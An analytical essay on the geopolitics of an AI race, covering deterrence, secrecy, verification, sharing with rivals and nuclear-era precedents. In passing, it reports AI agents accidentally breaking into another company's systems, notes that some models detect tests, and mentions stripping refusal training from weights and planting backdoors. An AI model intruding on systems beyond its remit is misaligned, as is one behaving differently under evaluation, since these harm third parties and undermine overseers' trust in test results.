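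Punishment deters an attack by threatening retaliation. It probably already deters a large missile strike on American or Chinese data centres, since both countries have nuclear weapons. But no one will believe a threat of nuclear war over a corrupted training run. Threatening the attacker's own AI may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race would willingly give up its weaker programme to ruin the leader's. Punishment also requires the victim to know who attacked, so the ability to trace covert attacks is useful to almost any government, and Mueller sees no real drawback to it.

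Reassurance makes peace more attractive. It could include transparency about AI projects, joint research or sharing technology. It works best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well. A leading state could also deliberately leave its AI industry open to attack, which is part of the MAIM proposal. That would be difficult for the United States because it has many data centres, owned by many private companies.

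The strategies for preventing an attack conflict with each other. A state can't make its AI as safe as possible from attack and also keep it vulnerable to reassure rivals. The missiles that make retaliation credible also look like preparations for an attack. Mueller therefore prefers measures that help one strategy without harming the others, such as spare capacity that protects AI research but can't hurt anyone. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military. The American government has limited influence over such claims, because AI companies attract investors by promising that AGI will change everything.

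Patell and Guest examine how a leading state could make its reassurances to rivals believable. Sacrifices made to show goodwill don't help much, because an aggressive government would make them too. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until it is strong enough to dominate them. Public promises are more believable if breaking them would hurt the government that made them, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries may be unable to.

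A stronger option is for the United States to put valuable assets in escrow, which it would get back only if it kept its promise. But an amount that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

The most ambitious way for the United States to reassure rivals would be to build AI that lacks the most threatening capabilities, or that refuses to help destroy another state even if the president orders it to. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can easily undo the training that makes them refuse. Rivals would also have to confirm that no secret model existed, that AI hadn't already invented weapons that work without its help, and that each model would build the same limits into its successor. A more modest step is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how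 a model should behave, which would signal restraint but not guarantee it.

Patell and Guest doubt that any of these measures would be enough if rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them. Real governments are less certain, so several imperfect measures together might be enough. If rivals expect to catch up, the promise may not have to last forever.

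Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy would toughen America's AI industry and prepare its forces for an AI-equipped enemy. It relies mainly on denial. They based it on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, and they don't intend it to win the race or slow it down. Rivals would gain less by attacking America if it led. If America fell behind, it would have less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to attack first. In the two-year example, that means raising what the laggard can count on next year above 0.1 without relying on the leader's promises.

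Rideout and MAIM therefore give opposite advice about data centres, though both borrow from the Cold War. The superpowers hid their missile submarines to reduce the temptation to strike first, and agreed to limit their missile defences for the same reason. A well-protected data centre could resemble either a hidden submarine or a missile defence. If AI can't defeat nuclear retaliation, protecting the data centre threatens nobody, and Rideout is the safer policy. But if AI might defeat nuclear retaliation, rivals would fear a data centre they couldn't destroy and would have a strong reason to attack before its owner finished building it.

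## Is a leader that hides its capabilities more dangerous?

Rivals can photograph a large data centre from space, but they can't see from the image how good the models inside it are. The leading state therefore has some ability to hide that a capability exists, how strong it is, or how its developers made it.

### What a state can hide

A state can hide some facts about a capability while revealing others, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. It hid the bomb's existence until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what the weapon could do to a city. Six days later it published the Smyth Report, which explained the general physics but left out the engineering details that a rival would need most. The government also kept the number of bombs secret, so other states could not tell how strong its arsenal was.

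An AI company hides a model's existence if it uses the model internally for months without announcing it. It hides the model's strength if it announces the model but withholds the results of tests of its hacking ability. It hides how the model was made if it keeps the weights, training data and algorithms to itself. American companies usually hide how they make even the models they sell, so a customer can measure how good a model is without learning how to build one.

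States have often found easy ways to show their strength. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) gives the example of Bismarck, the German chancellor, who showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations in 1887. The leader in AI could let a rival's scientists choose very hard problems, such as unsolved questions in mathematics, and then send them its AI's solutions. The scientists would learn roughly what the AI could do but very little about how it worked.

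A demonstration only shows that a state has a model at least that good. This is enough to frighten rivals, but to reassure them the state has to show that it has nothing stronger, which is much harder.

Knowing that a capability is possible also helps competitors, even if they still have to find a method. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched the full version of o1 in DeepSeek's own tests.

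### The dangers of secrecy

States that can't see what a rival is doing may assume the worst. During the Second World War, American and British scientists feared that Germany was ahead in building an atomic bomb, but the German army had given up on one by 1942. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt of the danger in 1939, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) argues that this ignorance was part of the reason the United States put speed ahead of safety. The United States went ahead with the first nuclear test although some of its physicists still worried slightly that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

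A secret that comes out at a bad time can cause a crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret, planning to announce them once they were ready. An American spy plane photographed them before then, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. The United States had put similar missiles in Turkey openly, which angered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but caused no comparable crisis. Secrecy wasn't the only difference, but Soviet officials had denied that they were sending such weapons, so the missiles looked like part of a plan for something worse.

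Secret weapons can't deter anyone, and neither can covert sabotage. During the Cuban missile crisis, American generals urged an invasion without knowing that Soviet troops on the island had about a hundred short-range nuclear warheads.

Outsiders can't correct mistakes they don't know about. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the leak until 1992. Outside researchers can't check a secret AI model for dangerous behaviour, and strict secrecy may also stop the developer's own staff from checking each other's work.

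### Why states keep each other guessing

If secrecy is dangerous, why do states choose it? *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) examines models in which two states start with no secrets from each other, invest in their militaries, then bargain over a dispute and fight if they can't agree.

If a state always bought the same amount of weapons, its rival would offer it terms to match. The state could then secretly buy fewer, save the money and still get the same terms. The rival knows this, so it can't be sure how strong the state is. Sometimes it will guess wrong, offer too little and cause a war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why governments spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. The argument also implies that a state may use secrecy to hide weak AI as well as strong AI.

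Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study what happens when a state suspects its rival of building a powerful new weapon. If the state can see the programme clearly, peace always holds in their model, however much the weapon would change the balance of power, because the threat of an attack before the weapon is ready deters the rival from building it. If the state can't see the programme, its rival may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret. The state knows this, so it may attack without firm evidence.

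It can be rational for a state to attack a rival that it only suspects of having a secret weapons programme. Suppose the state would lose 10 points if its rival got the weapon, and 1 point in a war that prevented this. It should attack if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the programme exists. If it would lose 6 points in the war, it should attack only if it thinks the chance is above 60%.

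Debs and Monteiro use this theory to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States expected an easy victory and thought a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein would be almost impossible to remove. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its leaders were also less confident that their intelligence agencies would detect threats in time. Iraq agreed in 2002 to let UN inspectors back in, but their findings were ambiguous. The United States invaded and found no nuclear weapons and no active programme to build them. North Korea did have a programme, but the United States didn't attack it because a war there would have been far more destructive, with North Korea able to do enormous damage to South Korea.

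The political scientist David Lake blames the Iraq war on bias and self-delusion instead. Many American officials were convinced that Iraq had a weapons programme, so overconfidence may explain the decision to invade better than uncertainty does. But Saddam also encouraged their mistake. The American team that investigated after the invasion concluded that he had wanted Iran, Israel and his own people to be unsure what weapons he had.

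The theory suggests that a secret AI project is most likely to provoke a war if its owner is weak. Against a nuclear power, suspicion is more likely to lead to sabotage. In the example, if sabotage was certain to work and reduced the saboteur's payoff by 0.1 points, a 1% suspicion would be enough to prompt it.

Revealing a capability helps rivals find a countermeasure. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long therefore expect a state to reveal a capability if rivals would struggle to counter it or if the state has others that could replace it, and otherwise to hide it. In the 1980s, the United States advertised its plans to hunt Soviet missile submarines but hid Canopy Wing, a project to disrupt the Soviet high command's communications, because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses the project relied on. An American soldier spying for the Eastern bloc disclosed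 the project.

If Green and Long are right, a state whose AI is good at hacking should hide the particular software flaws the AI has found, because rivals could fix them. It has less reason to hide the AI's skill at finding flaws, because rivals can't remove that skill by patching their software.

### The case for keeping secrets

In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI companies need to be much more secretive, protecting both the weights of their models and the ideas behind their algorithms. He expects algorithms to improve fast enough that a two-year lead would be worth roughly as much as having ten times as many chips. By comparison, he thinks American export controls have perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese companies.

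He most fears the theft of the weights of an AI that can do AI research, just before it sets off a rapid feedback loop. The thief could start the same loop immediately, even if it had been far behind. The United States would then lose the comfortable lead that he wants it to use for safety work.

He wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would need security clearances, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. He accepts that this would slow research, but he would rather have American research run at 90% of its present speed and stay secret than run at full speed while China copied everything.

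Nearly all of this protects information about how the AI works, and doesn't require the government to hide that a model exists or how strong it is. However, Aschenbrenner thinks China isn't yet spying as hard as it could because its leaders don't fully appreciate what AGI would mean. An impressive demonstration might change their minds and lead to more spying.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within one to two years. Such leaks could explain why China's best public models are still only months behind America's, but so could distillation, published research and the skill of China's own researchers.

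Secrecy about methods has worked before, at least to some extent. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor, and the physicist Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret. German scientists got a misleading result from impure graphite and chose heavy water, which was scarce. The German project had many other problems, so we can't tell how much the secrecy delayed it.

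Hiding that a capability exists can also avoid provoking rivals. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that no rival started its own programme in response, because none knew how far South Africa had got. By contrast, the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States made its own delayed satellite programme a priority and launched a satellite four months later.

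### Does knowing more make a race safer?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how knowledge of rivals affects the care that developers take. They worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Their model works like this:

1. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu). A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
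2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.
5. The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and the others get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster, so if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

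Suppose two states have capabilities of 2 and 1.7, with μ = 3 and e = 1. If each state knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. The leader chooses complete safety and still wins, so there is no risk of disaster.

Now suppose each state knows both numbers. The laggard is willing to drop all its precautions, which would give it a score of 1.7. The leader also needs a score of 1.7 to hold off the laggard, so it can have a safety level of at most 0.3. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 70%.

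But knowledge helps if the states' capabilities are far apart. If they are 1.2 and 0.1, a leader that doesn't know about its large lead chooses a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40% risk. If it knows, it can be completely safe and still win.

The paper's formulas give the average risk over all possible capabilities. For two teams, it looks like this:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
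|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| High enmity, skill matters less (e = 1, μ = 1.5) | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The world is always safest when teams don't know their own capabilities, because then no team knows that it's behind and needs to take risks. If teams do know their own capabilities, also learning the other team's increases the danger in the first two rows and reduces it in the third.

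Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a higher score only makes victory more likely. How much more likely depends on what they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.3 higher wins about 95% of the time if decisiveness is 10, but only 57% of the time if it is 1.

The result can reverse when luck plays a larger part in who wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues set enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6, the level at which a state with a 0.3 advantage wins roughly 86% of the time. Below that level, private knowledge is more dangerous.

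This happens because luck reduces the benefit of cutting corners, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Two states that know they are close will both become much more careful. If capabilities are secret, states become careful more slowly. A weak state that suspects it's behind keeps taking risks, and with some luck it may win and deploy an unsafe system.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races tend to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could predict fairly well when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased spending. If AI follows this pattern, openness will be safer early in the race and secrecy safer near the end. But nobody has measured how decisive the AI race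 is, and the model's threshold of 6 depends on its other numbers.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Secrecy had allowed the Soviet Union to exaggerate its strength, but this provoked the United States into building more missiles. This case and the others they use help explain the theory but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose cases that fit it.

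Both models measure the risk of an accident and leave out the risk that a rival will attack. If Debs and Monteiro are right, openness makes war less likely. So a leader that reveals its strength to a close rival might reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of an accident.

### Is ambiguity or speed the bigger danger?

Two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure about each other. She thinks reaching AGI quickly might be safer because it would end much of this uncertainty.

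Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to moves such as a blockade or sanctions, and so misread each other less often. This would help only if they trusted the simulations. She acknowledges that shared AI systems could reinforce mistaken assumptions, and that a state that opens up while its rival doesn't may lose its advantage.

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, thinks speed is the problem because competition leads developers to cut corners. In 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers were getting only days or weeks to test one. He also worries about "flash wars", in which automated weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene. Such a war might be over before anyone could use a diplomatic hotline.

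Part of the disagreement is about how long AGI will take. Kreps assumes 15 to 30 years, which would leave states guessing about each other for a long time. Brundage expects AI to do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he's right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and speeding up development would mostly leave less time for safety.

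Kreps and Brundage agree more about openness than about speed. Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can see roughly how well each other's models perform and how much computing power they use. Brundage wants common safety standards and a way to check that states follow them. A fast, secret race would worry them both, so Kreps's essay supports transparency more than racing.

### War games about the AI race

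Researchers have also explored these problems in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An independent expert questioned the game's three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

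Theft of model weights or algorithms was one of the most common events in the games. Deception was common too, even after players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Governments and the public kept reacting to the previous generation of AI because they didn't know what was coming next.

In the games, several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. When one side fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. As the facilitators ran more games, they became more worried about war and came to think that good outcomes often required an agreement that protected each state's independence and values.

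These findings are the impressions of facilitators who ran the games partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The rules may also have made theft easier or harder than it would be in reality. But the games suggest that keeping AI secret from the public is very different from keeping it secret from rival spies.

### Bohr's plea and Truman's remark

The atomic bomb project illustrates this difference. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was helping with the project, tried to persuade American and British leaders to tell the Soviet Union about it before the bomb was ready, and to start talks on controlling atomic energy. He didn't suggest sharing the designs. He thought the Soviets would find out about the bomb anyway, and that hearing about it from their wartime allies would do less damage to trust.

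Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill in May went badly. Roosevelt was more sympathetic in August, but in September he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret. They also wanted an inquiry into Bohr to make sure he wasn't leaking information, particularly to the Russians.

In July 1945, eight days after the first nuclear test, President Truman told Joseph Stalin at the Potsdam conference that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but didn't mention that it was atomic. Stalin showed little interest, because his spies had already told him about the project. He had known about it before Truman, who learned the details only after Roosevelt died in April.

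The secrecy had also given the project away. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. AI researchers in other countries could similarly infer that a secret project was under way if a company's best scientists suddenly stopped publishing, although many American AI companies already publish little about their methods.

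Bohr's plan might not have prevented an arms race. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb whatever Truman told him, and he ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima. But the United States gained very little by hiding the bomb's existence from the Soviet government, which already knew about it. Keeping the design secret was more useful, though less so because Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave much of it away.

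### Ways to reveal strength without revealing methods

Outside evaluators can measure what a model does without seeing how its developer made it. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, foreign governments can test it without asking permission, as the British AI Security Institute did with GLM-5.2. Evaluators of closed American models depend on the developer for access, and no evaluator can test a model they've never heard of. Beijing also may not believe what an American or British government body reports about an American model. Some models can detect tests, which makes even honestly reported results less reliable.

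To reassure rivals, a state would need to let them check its claims, a process Brundage compares to nuclear inspections. He suggests starting with computing power, because training the best models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies make them. But a country can operate a data centre in another country, and inspectors who know where the chips are may not know who is using them or for what. Better algorithms also let a state do more with the same chips.

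*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check how chips are used. During training, the chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from a fingerprint, but even a tiny change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. The developer would later show inspectors how it had trained the model, and the inspectors would rerun parts of the training on computers both sides trusted to see whether the fingerprints matched. With careful design, the inspectors could confirm that the developer had followed the rules without taking away a copy of the weights.

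This would be hard to set up and would work only for chips that inspectors know about. A state could still train a model on hidden chips, so verification would also need good records of chip sales and intelligence on secret data centres. Brundage suggests easier first steps, such as visits to each other's laboratories, talks between safety researchers, and advance notice of major new models.

The United States and China took a smaller step after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026. The American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

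The incident channel could prevent some misunderstandings. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Washington could explain the accident before Beijing concluded it was deliberate. But Beijing would have to answer the call and believe the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. Logs of what the agents had done would make the explanation more convincing, and the United States could share them without revealing the model's weights.

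## Would sharing with rivals make a lead safer?

A state that leads in AI could share some of its technology with rivals, as well as admitting inspectors to show them what it has. Rivals might then have less to fear from falling behind, but if the leader misjudged a hostile government, it would have armed an enemy. Whether sharing makes the lead safer depends largely on what the leader shares and whether it can take it back.

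### What a leader could share

The table starts with the things that transfer the least power.

| What the leader shares | What the rival gets | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Ways to make AI more reliable and easier to control | No |
| Benefits | Income, medicines or services that come from AI | It can stop future payments |
| Supervised access | Use of a model on the leader's servers | Yes, at any time |
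| Model weights | Its own copy of one model | No |
| Training methods | The ability to build similar models itself | No |
| Joint control of development | A say in what both states build next | It can leave, but the rival keeps what it learned |

Sharing is fairly safe for the leader if it can later withdraw what it shared, but then the rival can't count on still having it in five years. The rival can rely on something the leader can't withdraw, but so can every later government of the rival state, however hostile.

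With supervised access, the leader can read the rival's questions, refuse some of them and cut the rival off within minutes. Renting out computing power over the internet gives the leader similar control. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw this computing power as needed. But a rival's defence ministry wouldn't type its real plans into a computer that the leader controls, so supervised access would do little for the rival's military.

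A rival with a copy of the weights can run the model in private and remove its safeguards. Sharing training methods gives the rival more power, because they also help it build the next model if it has enough chips.

Joint control would be the most extensive form of sharing. Rivals sometimes build expensive technology together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ITER, an international fusion project that includes the United States, Russia and China. ITER is nine years behind schedule, and states that think they are in a race would find such a delay hard to accept.

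### The case for sharing

Sharing could prevent the war in the earlier two-year example. There, the laggard gets 1.2 from fighting now and at most 1.1 from peace.

Suppose the leader shares enough of its AI that the laggard's chance of winning a war next year falls to 50% instead of 30%. The laggard can then count on 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 next year, so peace is worth up to 1.3 to it and it doesn't attack. The leader also gains, because even if it gives up the whole prize this year, it keeps 0.7 next year, compared with the 0.4 it could expect from a war. The laggard doesn't have to trust the leader, as long as the leader can't take the AI back. If the leader can, the laggard's chance could still drop to 30%, and the laggard would again have a reason to attack.

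Benefits work differently, because they give the laggard something to lose. Suppose the leader promises the laggard AI income worth 0.2 next year if there is no war. The laggard prefers peace if it thinks the leader is more than 50% likely to pay. If the promised payment is 0.4, that threshold falls to 25%. So a rich leader can make up for some distrust by offering more.

Sharing could also make racing less attractive. Dennis and colleagues argue that a state which expects a share of the winnings loses less by coming second. It might do better to spend less on AI and take its share than to enter a risky race. Likewise, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that would otherwise race chooses to pause when the winner's advantage is small enough.

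### Benefits and capabilities have different effects

But Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing can make a race worse. If the leader shares its technology, a state that was too far behind to compete may decide it now has a chance.

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when two states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap between them divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how much a state loses when its rival succeeds. The laggard can overtake only by cutting corners on safety, and it will cut more of them the more it minds losing. Sharing capabilities can therefore lower the leader's safety by narrowing the gap, while sharing benefits can raise it by reducing enmity.

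| | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Shares capabilities | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Shares benefits | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Shares both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but whenever the gap is smaller than the enmity, the race becomes more dangerous as the gap narrows or the enmity grows.

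Sharing capabilities therefore makes war less likely in the two-year example but an accident more likely in this one. Sharing the benefits reduces both risks, but only if the rival believes the payments will continue.

### Openness in the short and long term

The most open way to share is to publish everything. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines what would happen if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

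He expects the short-term effects to be mostly good. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so more people can use what already exists. The medium term is less clear, because companies may invest less in research if competitors can use the results for free.

Bostrom's main worry is the period just before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, only chips and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose an AI needs six months of extra safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a long lead can do that work, but one in a close race would be overtaken by someone less careful. The present American lead would barely be long enough. A close race also discourages safety measures that make an AI less capable. He gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

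Publishing to everyone also adds competitors, and one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster. If each has an independent 10% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 19% with two developers and 88% with twenty. A leader that shared with a single rival would avoid most of this danger, provided the rival didn't pass the AI on.

In the long term, openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and it lets outsiders look for safety problems. Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because they get constant feedback on how well an AI works. He therefore favours openness about safety methods and goals, but is much more cautious about sharing code and algorithms.

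A developer could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing now and stopping later. Bostrom points out that this wouldn't reassure anyone, because a policy the developer can reverse isn't a credible promise to share. In 2017, for example, he described openness as part of OpenAI's brand, but the company's strongest models are now closed.

### Could sharing arm a hostile state?

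Sharing model weights or training methods would permanently strengthen a hostile state. A cautious leading state could start by sharing things that make both sides safer without helping either to fight. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

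AI safety is harder to separate from AI capability. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of working with a rival on safety. The work might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant a backdoor.

They think two areas are relatively promising. One is research on ways to verify claims, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The other is agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They consider shared research infrastructure and joint testing harder. To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, both governments might have to reveal knowledge they want to keep secret.

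Even verification tools carry a risk, because a state could hide a flaw in one and use it to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

Governments may be reluctant to share much even with friends. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes rules for what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell an international network of similar bodies, which China hadn't joined. The rules depend on whether the information is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. They produce three groups:

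- **"No Brainers"**, such as testing standards and incident definitions, which the institutes should share by default.
- **"Gray Area"** information, such as detailed testing methods and forecasts of future capabilities, which needs a decision each time.
- **"High Trust"** information, such as weights, algorithmic secrets and test results for unreleased models, which the institutes shouldn't share with the network by default.

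If model weights are too sensitive to share with a network of mostly friendly countries, it's hard to imagine Washington giving them to Beijing. But the safest things to share are also the least reassuring. For example, a common definition of an AI incident won't calm a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent. Verification is more useful because it transfers little power but makes other promises easier to believe. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to measure each other's nuclear tests while they were still enemies, and this helped them agree on arms control.

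### Could dangerous capabilities spread further?

A secret is easier to steal when two governments hold it instead of one. The rival might also pass the model on or publish it. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on better defences once dangerous models are public, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against.

This danger could also give rivals a reason to cooperate. In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, the two economies grow fastest if both states cooperate, but both choose sabotage. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps players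 cooperate by letting them punish cheats later. In an AI race, that punishment may come too late.

The outlook improves when Root includes dangers that build up and threaten both states, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others. These dangers could lead the rivals to cooperate on stopping that spread.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each state gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both commit sabotage. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then gets 1 more point from sabotage than from cooperation, whatever the other does. Now suppose each act of sabotage also creates a shared danger that takes r points from each state. If r is more than 1, each state does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A government that looks only one year ahead may underestimate r, because much of the damage comes later.

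The cooperation in Root's paper is meant to keep AI away from others, so the paper doesn't support sharing model weights. It's compatible with sharing safety findings, and with two rivals agreeing to guard their models better. But countries outside the agreement might see it as the kind of exclusive club that China says it opposes.

### Would the leader keep its word?

A leader has less reason to keep sharing with its rivals to preserve peace once they can no longer threaten it. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. They also note that rich countries often miss the UN's target for foreign aid. In 2023, only five of 31 exceeded it.

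Companies' promises can be just as fragile. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and planned to send anything above the cap to a non-profit. Early in 2025 Dennis and colleagues cited reports that OpenAI wanted to abandon this structure to attract investors, and the company removed the cap later that year.

A broken promise could leave the recipient worse off than if it had received nothing. A state that relied on the leader's AI to run its hospitals might neglect its own AI industry, and the leader could then threaten to cut off access during a dispute. Most work on benefit sharing is concerned with this happening to poorer countries. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), for example, worry in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI's benefits won't reach billions of people, especially outside the richest countries. China has its own frontier AI companies, so it would have less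 reason to accept such dependence.

Payments would be harder to stop if the rival owned part of the companies that earn the money. Bostrom suggests that competing developers could own stock in each other. But governments can seize foreign assets or block access to them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Shareholdings would work better if each side held roughly equal amounts of the other's stock, because each could then retaliate against a seizure. That balance wouldn't last if one side's companies became far more valuable.

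Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that benefit sharing could help states stop threatening to sabotage each other's AI and reach a verified agreement instead. For that to work, the states would have to decide who acts first.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced this problem in 1946, during its nuclear monopoly. In March, a group of advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspections alone couldn't stop states from secretly using civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. Their Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run the most dangerous nuclear plants itself. If inspectors found a state running such a plant, they would know at once that it was cheating.

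Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He had added punishments for violators and insisted that no country be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape them.

The order of events was roughly as follows:

1. States would agree on a system of control, including punishments, and put it into operation.
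2. The United States would then stop making bombs.
3. It would dispose of the bombs it had, and the authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out international controls separately, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

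Each proposal asked the other side to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, then trust the United States to give them up. Gromyko's would have had the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Even if both sides had carried out Baruch's plan, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, so the United States would have started any new race ahead.

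In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Soviet physicists started their first nuclear reactor on 25 December. Five days later the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

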